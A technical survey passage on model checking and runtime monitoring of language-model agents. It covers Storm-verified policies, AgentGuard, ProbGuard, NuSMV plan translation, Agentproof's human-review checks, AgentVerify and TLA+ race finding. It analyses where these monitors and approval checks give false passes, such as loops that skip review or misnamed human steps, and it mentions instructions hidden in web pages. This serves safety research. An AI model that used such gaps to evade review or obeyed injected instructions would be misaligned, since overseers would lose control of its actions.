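Gross's 2026 paper avoids both the random answers and the slow queries by using the language model only in advance. The language model receives the PRISM code and the specification and writes all the weights of a small neural network, which then controls the agent. The network always gives the same action for the same state, so anyone can reproduce the verification result.

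Writing weights directly is less strange than it sounds, because ReLU neurons can express simple rules. For whole numbers,

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can test whether a variable has reached a threshold. Further neurons combine such tests into rules like "if fuel is low and the station is to the left, go left".

If the network violates the specification, the language model receives the calculated probability and some of the network's decisions, then edits the weights. Gross tested the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Frozen Lake, a stock market and a taxi task that required two completed trips. In all 18 runs, the first network the program accepted already had the best possible probability, before any feedback from Storm, though in some runs the program had first rejected a faulty answer and prompted the model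 again.

These policies are much better than those of 2025, but the comparison is unfair. The language models had the full PRISM code and may have seen the published benchmarks in training. The tasks were also small, with at most 16,496 states and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Even so, 40 of the 95 answers in the paper's experiments described a network of the wrong shape, mostly because a matrix had a few rows too many or too few.

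The checks themselves are more informative than the success rate. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of the states, yet they completed both trips with probability 1, because their mistakes did not affect the outcome. In another experiment the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U trips = 2).

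One network satisfied the requirement with 38 per cent of its actions optimal. The language model then corrected it using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share to 98.4 per cent but reduced the probability of satisfying the requirement to zero. A test score averaged over states would have ranked the corrected network above the original, even though only the original satisfied the requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1.

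Gross also checked the six networks written for two trips on a three-trip task. Four completed the third trip with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-trip model ends at the second trip, so no check of that model could have shown this difference.

### Models learned from an agent's behaviour

If nobody can write the MDP by hand, developers can try to estimate it from records of the agent at work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) does this while the agent is running. The developer defines a list of states and actions and adds a logging call to the agent's code. AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another, uses these counts to update an MDP, and regularly checks it with Storm. If a probability crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

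Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that uses 14 tools to fix bugs. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard can estimate how likely a repair is to succeed and how many more cycles it will take. An operator could stop the agent if the expected number of cycles is too high. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and does not measure whether it prevents failures.

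One of AgentGuard's suggested queries computes the *maximum* probability of success, which assumes that the agent always takes the best action in the estimated MDP. The agent's actual choices, which AgentGuard has also observed, may be worse, so this figure can overstate the chance of success, although the maximum probability of failure is a cautious estimate.

The larger limitation is that Storm's results are correct only for the chain it is given, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the van's probabilities were unknown and had to be estimated by watching it creep on ice 50 times. If it crashes with probability 0.02 each time, the chance of seeing no crash is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If that happens, the estimated chain has no transition to "crash", and Storm calculates a crash probability of exactly zero. Exhaustive search cannot find a transition that is missing from the chain. Koohestani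 acknowledges that this kind of monitoring cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

A common remedy is to add one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle. With three possible next states and no crash in 50 observations, the estimated crash probability becomes 1/(50 + 3), or 1.9 per cent. This happens to be close to the true value, but the estimate would be the same if the true value were one in a million. Being 95 per cent confident that the crash probability is below 0.001 requires about 3,000 observations without a crash.

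*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates a Markov chain in advance and uses it during operation to warn of likely safety violations. Its household agent runs on the language model GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. A typical requirement is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. For this requirement, the states record only whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether its time outside has passed the limit. If the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

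| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

The warning is useful because it removes about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour, though it also removes about a fifth of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold is safer, but the agent then completes few tasks.

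Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated self-driving car, which does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard warned of a collision up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.3, the only threshold they tested without false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for the car and between 530 and 100,000 for the household agent. Even an error of 0.1 is large, because a reported risk of 1 per cent could mean a true risk of 11 per cent. The figures for the car also assume that transitions missing from the recordings are impossible. Adding one to each transition count would avoid this assumption, but the car's state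 changes so rarely that a guarantee would then require an impractically large number of runs.

These bounds do not account for a poor choice of states. If the agent's next action depends on something the states leave out, such as an earlier instruction in the conversation, more data will not correct the chain. This is the same problem as the van's memory, but here recorded runs allow a test for it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a chain in which the next state depends only on the current one with a chain in which it depends on the last two. If the second fits clearly better, the first is inadequate. On seven sets of simulated runs, the paper's estimated chains predicted the share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps, with an error of at most 0.053. The paper leaves real coding-agent records for future work.

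Two other 2026 projects address the choice of states, which AgentGuard leaves to the developer. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the states from recorded runs, and *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group similar actions and observations. Both methods save work, but the learned model still describes the agent only under the conditions of the recordings. The probabilities can change when the agent's language model is updated, or when an attacker hides instructions unlike anything in the recordings in a web page.

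## Plans translated into NuSMV by a language model

AgentGuard and ProbGuard need recordings of an agent that has already acted. A model checker can check whether a plan works before the agent carries it out, but someone must first translate the plan into a finite model. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model do the translation.

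Researchers at J.P. Morgan AI Research gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plain-language descriptions of a situation, a goal and a plan, along with one worked example of a translation. The language model wrote a NuSMV model of the plan and an LTL formula for the goal, so no expert in formal methods had to write either. NuSMV then checked the model against the formula.

### A three-step plan in NuSMV

Suppose a robot and a parcel are both in the office, and the parcel should be in the lab. The plan is to pick up the parcel, drive to the lab and put the parcel down. In the encoding that Ramani and colleagues describe, this could become:

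```
MODULE main
VAR
  stage      : {s0, s1, s2, done};
  holding    : boolean;
  robot_lab  : boolean;
  parcel_lab : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(stage)      := s0;
  init(holding)    := FALSE;
  init(robot_lab)  := FALSE;
  init(parcel_lab) := FALSE;
  next(stage) := case
      stage = s0 : s1;
      stage = s1 : s2;
      TRUE       : done;
    esac;
  next(holding) := case
      stage = s0 & robot_lab = parcel_lab : TRUE;
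      stage = s2 & holding                : FALSE;
      TRUE                                : holding;
    esac;
  next(robot_lab) := case
      stage = s1 : TRUE;
      TRUE       : robot_lab;
    esac;
  next(parcel_lab) := case
      stage = s2 & holding : robot_lab;
      TRUE                 : parcel_lab;
    esac;
LTLSPEC F parcel_lab
```

Each fact about the situation becomes a Boolean variable, such as "robot_lab", which is true if the robot is in the lab and false if it is in the office. The starting situation sets the initial values. Each action becomes a guarded update, with the action's precondition as the guard and its effect as the update. Here the robot can pick up the parcel only where the parcel is, and put it down only while holding it. The variable "stage" keeps the actions in the order of the plan, and the goal becomes a formula of the form F(goal).

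The model has a single run:

| stage | holding | robot_lab | parcel_lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | false | false | false |
| s1 | true | false | false |
| s2 | true | true | false |
| done | false | true | true |

The parcel is in the lab in the last state, which repeats forever, so the specification holds. If the plan were to drive first and pick up the parcel afterwards, the guard for picking it up would fail, because the parcel would still be in the office. The robot would then have nothing to put down in the lab, and NuSMV would return this run as a counterexample.

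A plan can pass this check and still be faulty. Suppose it begins with "put down the parcel", which is impossible because the robot isn't holding anything. The guard blocks the update, but the stage variable moves on, and the remaining steps achieve the goal. F(goal) also accepts a plan that takes the parcel to the lab and then brings it back. Both faults disappear if the stage variable waits whenever a guard is false and the formula is

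F(stage = done ∧ parcel_lab).

Ramani and colleagues mention guards only for updates to the facts, though GPT-5 may have added others in some translations. They also use bounded model checking, which can miss a failure unless the bound is at least the number of steps in the plan.

### Results on PlanBench

PlanBench is a set of planning tasks for testing language models. In one task, the model must say whether a given plan works and, if not, why. Ramani and colleagues tested only whether the plan works. They classified a case as unresolved if the translation produced a parsing error, and left these cases out of the accuracy figures. For comparison, they had the same language models judge the plans without NuSMV.

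| Language model | Verdict from | Unresolved | Accuracy on resolved cases | Accuracy if unresolved counts as wrong | Valid plans accepted (resolved cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89% | 93.34% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o | NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34% | 45.54% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 80.37% | 67.99% |

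The published figures imply that about 56 per cent of the plans GPT-4o resolved were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have been more accurate than its NuSMV verdicts.

Ramani and colleagues are generous in concluding that GPT-5 can produce formal models without a significant loss in performance. GPT-5 made ten times as many errors with NuSMV as without it, even excluding the unresolved cases, and took three times as long. Letting GPT-5 judge the unresolved plans directly would raise the overall accuracy only to about 96 per cent.

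Of every 1,000 resolved plans, NuSMV wrongly rejected about 38 and wrongly accepted about three, wrong acceptance being the more dangerous error. The direct judgement made about two errors of each kind, so the two methods were almost equally good for an operator who mainly wants to avoid bad plans. The imbalance in NuSMV's errors is plausible because a plan reaches its goal only if every step works. A mistake in one guard or initial value is therefore more likely to block the run than to make a bad plan appear to succeed.

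### What NuSMV adds to a fixed plan

A model checker is useful because it explores every possible run, but a fixed plan has only one, so a short program that applies the actions in order and checks each precondition gives the same result. Planning researchers already have such a program, VAL, which validates plans for problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

Every action in the PlanBench experiment had one definite effect. Exhaustive search would become worthwhile if actions could have several outcomes. If the robot's gripper sometimes slips, the update for picking up the parcel becomes a choice between true and false, and NuSMV finds the run in which the parcel stays behind. A plan with ten uncertain steps can have 1,024 runs, and a language model reading the plan could easily overlook a bad one.

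Ramani and colleagues argue from guarantees as much as from accuracy. A language model's direct judgement is only an opinion, whereas anyone can inspect a NuSMV model, and NuSMV always returns the same verdict for the same model. But the translation is not deterministic. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so translating the same plan again may produce a different NuSMV model and a different verdict. Inspection helps if somebody does it, but for a three-step plan, checking the code above takes more effort than checking the plan.

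The counterexample may be a greater advantage, because it shows where the plan fails. For instance, if the robot drives off too early, "holding" is still false in the third state. The experiment left out PlanBench's original question of why a plan fails, and the counterexample would help answer it.

One could also use both methods and send every disagreement to a person. If GPT-5's direct judgement is as accurate on the resolved plans as it is overall, it would be right in at least nine out of ten disagreements, and the person would mostly be correcting translations. Both verdicts also depend on the same language model's reading of the text, so if it misses a sentence saying that the lab is locked, both may accept the plan.

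A verdict can be correct even when the translation is wrong. Ramani and colleagues acknowledge that in several instances GPT-5's model passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. If the plan was valid, the result counted as a success. Similarly, a model that wrongly blocks an action gives the right verdict on an invalid plan for the wrong reason. The 95.89 per cent therefore measures how often the verdict is right, and the share of faithful models may well be lower.

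### Valid syntax with the wrong meaning

Suppose the language model had written

```
init(parcel_lab) := TRUE;
```

NuSMV would accept this line, and F parcel_lab would be true at the start of every run, so every plan would pass, including a plan to do nothing. This is the translation problem, in which the output follows the rules of the formal language but describes a different situation. Dantas and colleagues regard it as the root cause of false assurance, where a correct proof about the wrong model makes people trust an unsafe plan.

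*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers published up to April 2026 and finds the same weakness across the field. It concludes that language models are generally good at writing and repairing syntax but struggle with meaning. Only seven of the papers generate models for model checking. In one of these, by Saccon and colleagues, a language model writes a Markov decision process from a plain-language description, and the model checker Storm calculates the best policy for a robot. This method could supply the environment models that developers of language-model agents usually lack, if the language model gets the transitions and probabilities right.

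Measuring the problem requires a reference translation and a way to recognise equivalent ones. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides both in a benchmark of 145,918 descriptions paired with correct PDDL. A planning task in PDDL has a domain file, which defines the possible actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. The language model receives the description and the domain file and must write the problem file.

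Two correct problem files can look quite different. If there are only three blocks, "a is on b and b is on c" already implies that c is on the table and nothing is on a, so a goal may list these facts or leave them out. Planetarium's algorithm handles this in three steps:

1. Turn the objects and facts of each file into a graph.
2. Add every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. Check whether renaming the objects can make the two graphs identical.

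Zuo and colleagues prove that this test is exact for their definition of equivalence. The test needs a separate implementation of the second step for each domain, and they provide three, for stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the intended problem. The best result, 34.2 per cent, came from Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, after training on examples from the benchmark. A developer who checked only whether a planner could find a plan would have accepted almost all of GPT-4o's answers, though most were incorrect.

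Many of GPT-4o's errors came from giving objects types, such as "block" or "room", in domains that do not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, so the figures do not show that GPT-4o misunderstood three quarters of the descriptions.

The figures, which Dantas and colleagues still cited in 2026, are also out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer language models on samples of about 60 Planetarium tasks. Each language model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and a second language-model call that acted as a critic. They also tried tasks in PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numbers. The table gives the results without a worked example and, after the slash, with one:

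| Language model | Planetarium: equivalent to the reference | PDDL 2.1: accepted by all automatic checks | PDDL 2.1: same encoding as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% / 42% | 50% / 73% | 0% / 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% / 98% | 98% / 97% | 7% / 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 25% / 22% |

Most of the improvement on Planetarium comes from better language models rather than from the feedback. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got at least 93 per cent right on the first attempt, while GPT-4.1-mini, with the same prompts for writing and repairing PDDL, stayed near GPT-4o's old result. Even 60 correct answers out of 60 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 5 per cent.

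The results for PDDL 2.1 are harder to interpret because no test of equivalence was available. Rosa and colleagues instead checked whether each answer had the same objects, facts, goal and optimisation target as the reference, ignoring object names. This check is too strict, because a different encoding may describe the same task. On Planetarium, without a worked example, only 77 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers passed the strict comparison, although all were equivalent to the reference. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports a similar effect for queries to UPPAAL's statistical engine, where comparing the text of the formulas substantially underestimated how many were correct. The share of correct answers for PDDL 2.1 could therefore lie anywhere between the strict figures and nearly 100 per cent.

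Planetarium is also an easy version of the problem. A manager might ask for "a sensible delivery schedule" without giving any facts or actions. Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and often state the facts one by one, as in "b1 is on the table", and the domain file already contains the correct actions. Ramani's language models had to write the actions as well.

Outside a benchmark, there is no reference to compare with. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 translations by hand to see whether the language-model critic could replace the reference. The critic agreed with them in only 13 cases. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A stronger language model may be a better critic, but acceptance by this one is not reliable evidence that a translation is faithful.

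### What a user can correct by hand

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built *VeriPlan* to involve users in the check, because they know what their request was supposed to mean. Users describe a planning task and its rules in plain words, e.g. a week's appointments or a dinner with several dishes. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts the rules. It sorts each rule into one of six categories, such as fixed times or the order of events, and uses that category's template to write an LTL formula. It then translates the formulas and the plan into the language of the model checker PRISM, and the rules back into English for the user.

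Users can correct three things:

- They can tick a rule to confirm it or leave it out.
- They can describe what is wrong with a rule and have GPT-4 write it again.
- They can set the strictness of each rule with a slider.

VeriPlan then reports which rules the plan breaks, and GPT-4 has up to three attempts at a plan.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly more useful than all three, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. They also rated it higher for satisfaction and output quality than either GPT-4 alone or the version without rule correction. When they could not correct the rules, five of the twelve gave up within two attempts because they could see that the rules were wrong. These are ratings by a small group, and the paper does not report how many plans were correct.

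The sliders make it harder to interpret the result when a plan passes verification. VeriPlan randomly selects which rules to check and is less likely to select less strict ones. If a plan breaks a soft rule, VeriPlan still counts it as valid but notifies the user. In a hospital scenario, a counsellor had to escort family members to another room one at a time. One participant set the slider to 70 per cent for the rule that nobody travels without the counsellor, although the scenario presented it as a safety protocol. Four of the twelve participants said they did not understand what the percentages did.

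Checking the English version of a rule can reveal that GPT-4 misunderstood the request, but it may not reveal an error in the formula. VeriPlan's own templates contain such errors. For "the meatballs cannot be cooked until the ingredients are mixed", the printed formula is

G(¬brown U mix).

The formula would be right without the G, which requires the "until" condition to be true at every step. At a step where the cook browns the meatballs, that condition is true only if the cook is also mixing then, so the formula rejects the correct plan of mixing first and browning afterwards.

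For a dinner party on Wednesday at six, the template is

G(Wednesday ∧ 6pm) → F party.

Read literally, this says that if it is always six o'clock on Wednesday, there will eventually be a party. Time passes in every plan, so every plan satisfies it. Even if the G covered the whole formula, a party on Friday would do. The correct version is

G((Wednesday ∧ 6pm) → party).

GPT-4 may have repaired some of these errors when it rewrote the formulas for PRISM. If it didn't, a user who read "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at six" would have had no reason to object. Showing the user a few short plans that satisfy or violate each formula would help, because someone who has never seen temporal logic can still tell that a party on Friday is wrong.

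## Workflow graphs and control code of language-model agents

The program around a language model controls which tools the language model may call, where its answers go and when a person has to approve an action. Because the program is ordinary code, a checker can examine it before release without querying the language model. The program changes only when a developer edits it, whereas the language model writes a new plan for every request, and each plan needs its own translation for the checker.

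The finite model represents the language model as a component that may return any output. The check therefore covers the worst choice at every branch, including choices caused by instructions hidden in a web page.

A passing result for the model applies to the real agent only if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every action the agent can take and all the effects of those actions. For example, a tool that runs shell commands can also send e-mail, so the model has to let a step that uses this tool do whatever any other step can do.

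### From framework code to a graph

Many developers build agents with a framework that executes an explicit workflow graph, in which nodes are steps and edges are permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads this graph from the developer's code and checks it. The graph has one entry and any number of exits. Its other nodes are tools, language-model calls, routers (which choose a branch), human steps, nested workflows or pass-through steps. Each tool node lists the tools it uses.

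Agentproof supports four frameworks, which describe workflows in quite different ways:

| Framework | What the developer writes | How Agentproof obtains the graph |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | nodes and edges, with markers for start and end | reads them directly and infers each node's kind from its tools and name |
| CrewAI | a list of tasks, run in order or assigned by a manager | makes one node per task and adds edges for the order, the manager and dependencies |
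| AutoGen | a group of agents that take turns | makes an edge for each permitted change of speaker and adds an entry and an exit |
| Google ADK | agents nested in sequences, parallel groups and loops | flattens the nesting into one graph |

With Agentproof, nobody has to write a model by hand. Xavier and colleagues estimate that the equivalent Promela model of a workflow with eight nodes would take about 60 lines. AJPF also worked from the agent's own program, but it executed that program in full. Agentproof reads only the graph, so its model leaves out whatever a step does with its data.

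On 27 small test workflows, the extractors found exactly the nodes and edges that the researchers had annotated by hand. The test workflows were simplified stand-ins for framework objects, and code from real projects is probably less tidy.

### Six checks on an e-mail workflow

The paper's running example sorts incoming e-mails by urgency and answers them. A developer has added a drafting step for normal e-mails but forgotten to connect it to the sending step. This graph fits the description and the paper's count of eight nodes and seven edges:

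```
start  -> classify -> router
router -> urgent_handler -> send -> end
router -> normal_handler -> draft_response
```

Agentproof runs six structural checks, which need only the graph and the labels on its nodes and edges:

1. *Every exit is reachable from the entry.* The graph passes, because urgent e-mails reach the end.
2. *Every reachable node can reach an exit.* A backward search from the end marks "send", "urgent_handler", "router", "classify" and "start". It never reaches "normal_handler" or "draft_response", so the graph fails.
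3. *Only exits lack outgoing edges.* The graph fails at "draft_response".
4. *All edges that leave a router are labelled as conditional.* The graph passes if the developer has labelled both branches.
5. *The graph contains a human step*, if the user demands one. This graph has none.
6. *Every tool node names its tools.* The graph passes if "send" lists the e-mail tool.

Agentproof prints this path for the dead end: start, classify, router, normal_handler, draft_response. Xavier and colleagues point out that a filter on the running agent would not detect the fault until a normal e-mail arrived. This argument is weak here, because the first ordinary test would use a normal e-mail. The check is more useful for branches that testers rarely reach.

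The second check is the CTL property AG EF exit, which requires that the exit be reachable from every node the agent can reach. A graph that over-approximates the agent can satisfy this property even when the agent does not. For example, the only edge out of a loop may depend on a condition that is never true, so the graph passes but the agent runs forever. A failure is more informative because, if the graph includes every transition the agent can make, an agent that reaches a node with no path to the exit cannot finish.

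### A human step on every path

Suppose the developer tries to repair the workflow by adding a "human_review" node between "draft_response" and "send". The fifth check now passes because the graph contains a human step, but urgent e-mails still go out without review.

An optional, stricter check requires that every path from the entry to a sensitive tool pass a human step. Agentproof tests this by deleting all human nodes, together with their edges, and searching again from the entry. After "human_review" has gone, the search still finds

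start, classify, router, urgent_handler, send,

which is a path without a review. If the developer also sends urgent e-mails through "human_review", the search can no longer reach "send" and the check passes. The method is exact for the graph, because a path that avoids every human node survives the deletion, and a path that uses one does not.

The check can miss a skipped review in a loop. Suppose the program may rewrite a bounced message and send it again, which adds the edges send → rewrite → send. With "human_review" deleted, "send" is still unreachable from the start, so the check passes. But the rewritten message goes out without review, on the stale approval of the original. A further search from each sensitive node would find the loop.

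The check also proves only that the agent visits the human step. If approval and rejection both lead to "send", the graph still passes even though the reviewer has no influence.

### Policies as automata

Agentproof has a small policy language, with seven forms, for requirements about order. It translates each policy into a finite automaton and searches the product of the graph and the automaton, much as the monitor in the first e-mail example ran alongside the model. The policy `G !tool:drop_table`, which forbids deleting a database table, needs two automaton states, "safe" and "violated". The same automata can monitor the agent as it runs.

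One sample policy is meant to ensure that someone approves each deployment of new software:

```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

Read literally, this requires an approval *after* the deployment, so a run that deploys first and is approved later satisfies it. The intended property is ¬deploy W approve, which the policy language cannot express directly because it permits negation only in the form "never".

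The form "a, then eventually b" has a second weakness. It is a liveness property, so no finite run can violate it. Agentproof therefore reinterprets it to mean that b must follow before a occurs again. After a, the printed automaton waits for b and reports an error only if a second a comes first. A workflow that drafts one message, sends it without review and stops would pass the policy "draft, then eventually review", because the automaton is still waiting when the workflow ends. Yet Xavier and colleagues report that the search found a missing review after a draft in one workflow. Either that workflow could draft twice, or the program treats an unfinished wait as an error, contrary to the printed definition.

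The search can miss violations when branches run in parallel, although Xavier and colleagues state that it never misses one because the paths through the graph include everything the agent can do. Another sample policy requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. Suppose one branch fetches and immediately anonymises the data while a parallel branch performs four unrelated steps. Each path follows only one branch, so the policy holds on every path. In a real run, the four steps may fall between the fetch and the anonymisation, breaking the policy. SPIN would find this run if a modeller represented the branches as two processes.

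### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects. Two had dead ends, one had an exit that the agents could never reach because they took turns forever, one had a router with unconditional edges, and one had a tool node without tools. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step.

The researchers wrote these workflows and put representative faults into them, so the figures do not measure how common such faults are in practice. The count of ten comes from the weaker check, and a low-risk workflow may not need a human step. Agentproof's precision for this check was 0.75 with one false alarm, which implies that only three of the ten were clear violations, one was the false alarm, and six were debatable.

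No product of graph and automaton exceeded 24 states (12 nodes times two automaton states). On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds. The graph has no variables, so state explosion does not arise. The lack of variables also means that Agentproof assumes that every branch is possible. In the repaired e-mail agent from the beginning, the shortcut from draft to send is harmless because the approval flag is always false there. A graph without the flag still contains the shortcut, so the stricter check would report it.

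False alarms are tolerable in a safety check, but other limits can make a pass wrong:

- In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would take "manager_approval" for a language-model call, which causes a false alarm. It would also accept a step called "humanize_text" as a reviewer. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's own markers for interruptions instead.
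- Only tool nodes list their tools. The paper's AutoGen example has three language-model nodes and no tool nodes, so if these agents call tools within their own turns, the stricter check has no sensitive node to find.
- Some frameworks let a program change its graph while it runs. The earlier verdict does not cover the new graph.

The approach also needs a workflow that restricts the order of tool calls. If a language model may call any tool after any other, the graph contains every order of calls and can satisfy almost no policies except bans on tools that are absent from the graph.

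### Recorded runs instead of all runs

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint from April, likewise treats the language model as a nondeterministic part of a finite-state machine. It offers 23 LTL templates in four groups:

| Group | Templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6 | The agent writes no personal data to memory. Each read is followed by a consistency check. |
| Tools | 7 | High-risk calls need human approval. The agent never deletes something and later sends an e-mail. |
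| External services and skills | 5 | Every request eventually receives a response. The agent uses only permitted skills. |
| People | 5 | A person confirms each critical action within k steps. No answer is deceptive. |

The deletion rule can be written as G(delete → G ¬email). Temporal logic suits this rule because neither deleting nor emailing is wrong on its own, and many harmless steps may come between them. The confirmation rule has the same fault as Agentproof's deployment policy, unless "critical action" means the request to act rather than the action itself.

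Other templates depend on facts that the control code does not contain. A program can easily record which tool the agent called, but something outside the model, perhaps a second language model, has to decide whether an answer is deceptive. The result of checking the formula G ¬deceptive is only as reliable as that decision.

*AgentVerify* describes its method as model checking in its title, but its evaluation checks only recorded runs. It adds hooks to the agent's framework, maps each recorded event to one of about 120 states, and compares the finished sequence with the formulas. Each recording contains only one path, so if the agent asked for approval in that run, the check cannot reveal that a different answer from the language model would have made the agent skip the approval step.

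The test agent used GPT-4-turbo and 15 tools, in scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. The analysis of recordings gave the correct verdict in 13 of 15 scenarios (86.67 per cent). The best alternative, a check against a single overall contract, was correct in 12 (80 per cent). Three repetitions gave the same score, but repeating the 15 scenarios does not make them more representative. A result of 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 60 and 98 per cent.

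A verifier that judged the language model's output directly was right in 13.33 per cent of cases. *AgentVerify* takes this as confirmation that such verification is currently intractable, but random guessing would do better on yes-or-no verdicts, so the score probably reflects how this particular verifier was set up.

### Race conditions in the Claude Agent SDK

Neither of these programs covers the code of the framework that runs the agent. That code handles cancelled requests, late tool results and several tasks at once, much like the Remote Agent's executive, and can have the same kind of error.

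In a September 2026 post on X, Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, described an attempt to find such errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that he had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that appear only when concurrent steps happen in a certain order.

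Lean is a proof assistant, so only the TLA+ part involved model checking. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, add that the models covered parts of the SDK. Neither account identifies which of the 16 fixes came from which tool. The race conditions are the findings most likely to have come from TLA+, and Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, attributes them to it. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for coding agents that follows Cherny's method, likewise uses TLA+ for thread interleaving and shutdown, and Lean for arithmetic and sequential code.

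A TLA+ model describes each transition by a formula, in which a prime marks a variable's next value. The following invented example has a worker that puts tool results into a queue, which another part of the program may close at any time:

```
VARIABLES pc, open, lost

Init  == pc = "check" /\ open = TRUE /\ lost = FALSE
Check == pc = "check" /\ open /\ pc' = "put"
         /\ UNCHANGED <<open, lost>>
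Put   == pc = "put" /\ pc' = "check" /\ lost' = ~open
         /\ UNCHANGED open
Close == open /\ open' = FALSE /\ UNCHANGED <<pc, lost>>
Idle  == pc = "check" /\ ~open
         /\ UNCHANGED <<pc, open, lost>>
Next  == Check \/ Put \/ Close \/ Idle
```

The variable "pc" is the worker's next step. The signs `/\`, `\/` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not". The worker first checks that the queue is open and then puts its result in. The property is `[]~lost`, TLA+'s notation for G ¬lost. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, lists the reachable states one by one and finds this run:

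| Action | pc | open | lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | check | true | false |
| Check | put | true | false |
| Close | put | false | false |
| Put | check | false | true |

The queue closes between the worker's check and its next step, just as the Remote Agent's signal arrived between a comparison and a wait. TLC needs a finite model, so the modeler also has to fix the number of threads or the length of a queue, and a fault that requires three threads does not appear in a model with two.

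TLA+ can only express properties that must hold on every run. Wayne notes that it has no direct way to state that something remains possible, which CTL writes as AG EF, or to compare two runs. It also cannot express probabilities, so TLC cannot check the properties that Storm checked for language models on Frozen Lake.

### A checked model and unchecked code

If a language model combined "Check" and "Put" into one indivisible action, TLC would find no lost results, even though the real program can lose one.

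This is the main criticism of Cherny's experiment. Tolmach and Klaus call such a model Claude's interpretation of the code and point out that it may leave out, for example, an error path. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the matter, but they cite outside evidence. In the benchmark SysMoBench, Claude had to write a TLA+ model of how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol by which several servers agree on a common record. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. TLA+ models written by leading language models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only around 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

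This criticism applies less to the 16 fixes than to a proof of correctness, because a developer can try to reproduce each reported fault in the real program. Pi's add-on does this by mapping each counterexample to lines of source code and trying to trigger it there. It also inserts deliberate mistakes to check whether each property detects them, which guards against properties that pass vacuously.

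Several techniques tie the model more closely to the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator, because correcting one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. If the model is executable, one can also run it and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) describes models of two production Raft libraries, one of them etcd's. Antithesis built the models with AI and connected them to the code by trace validation, which records runs of the real program and checks that the model permits each of them. A recorded run that the model forbids proves that the model is not an over-approximation, but even a model that permits every recorded run may lack other runs of the program.

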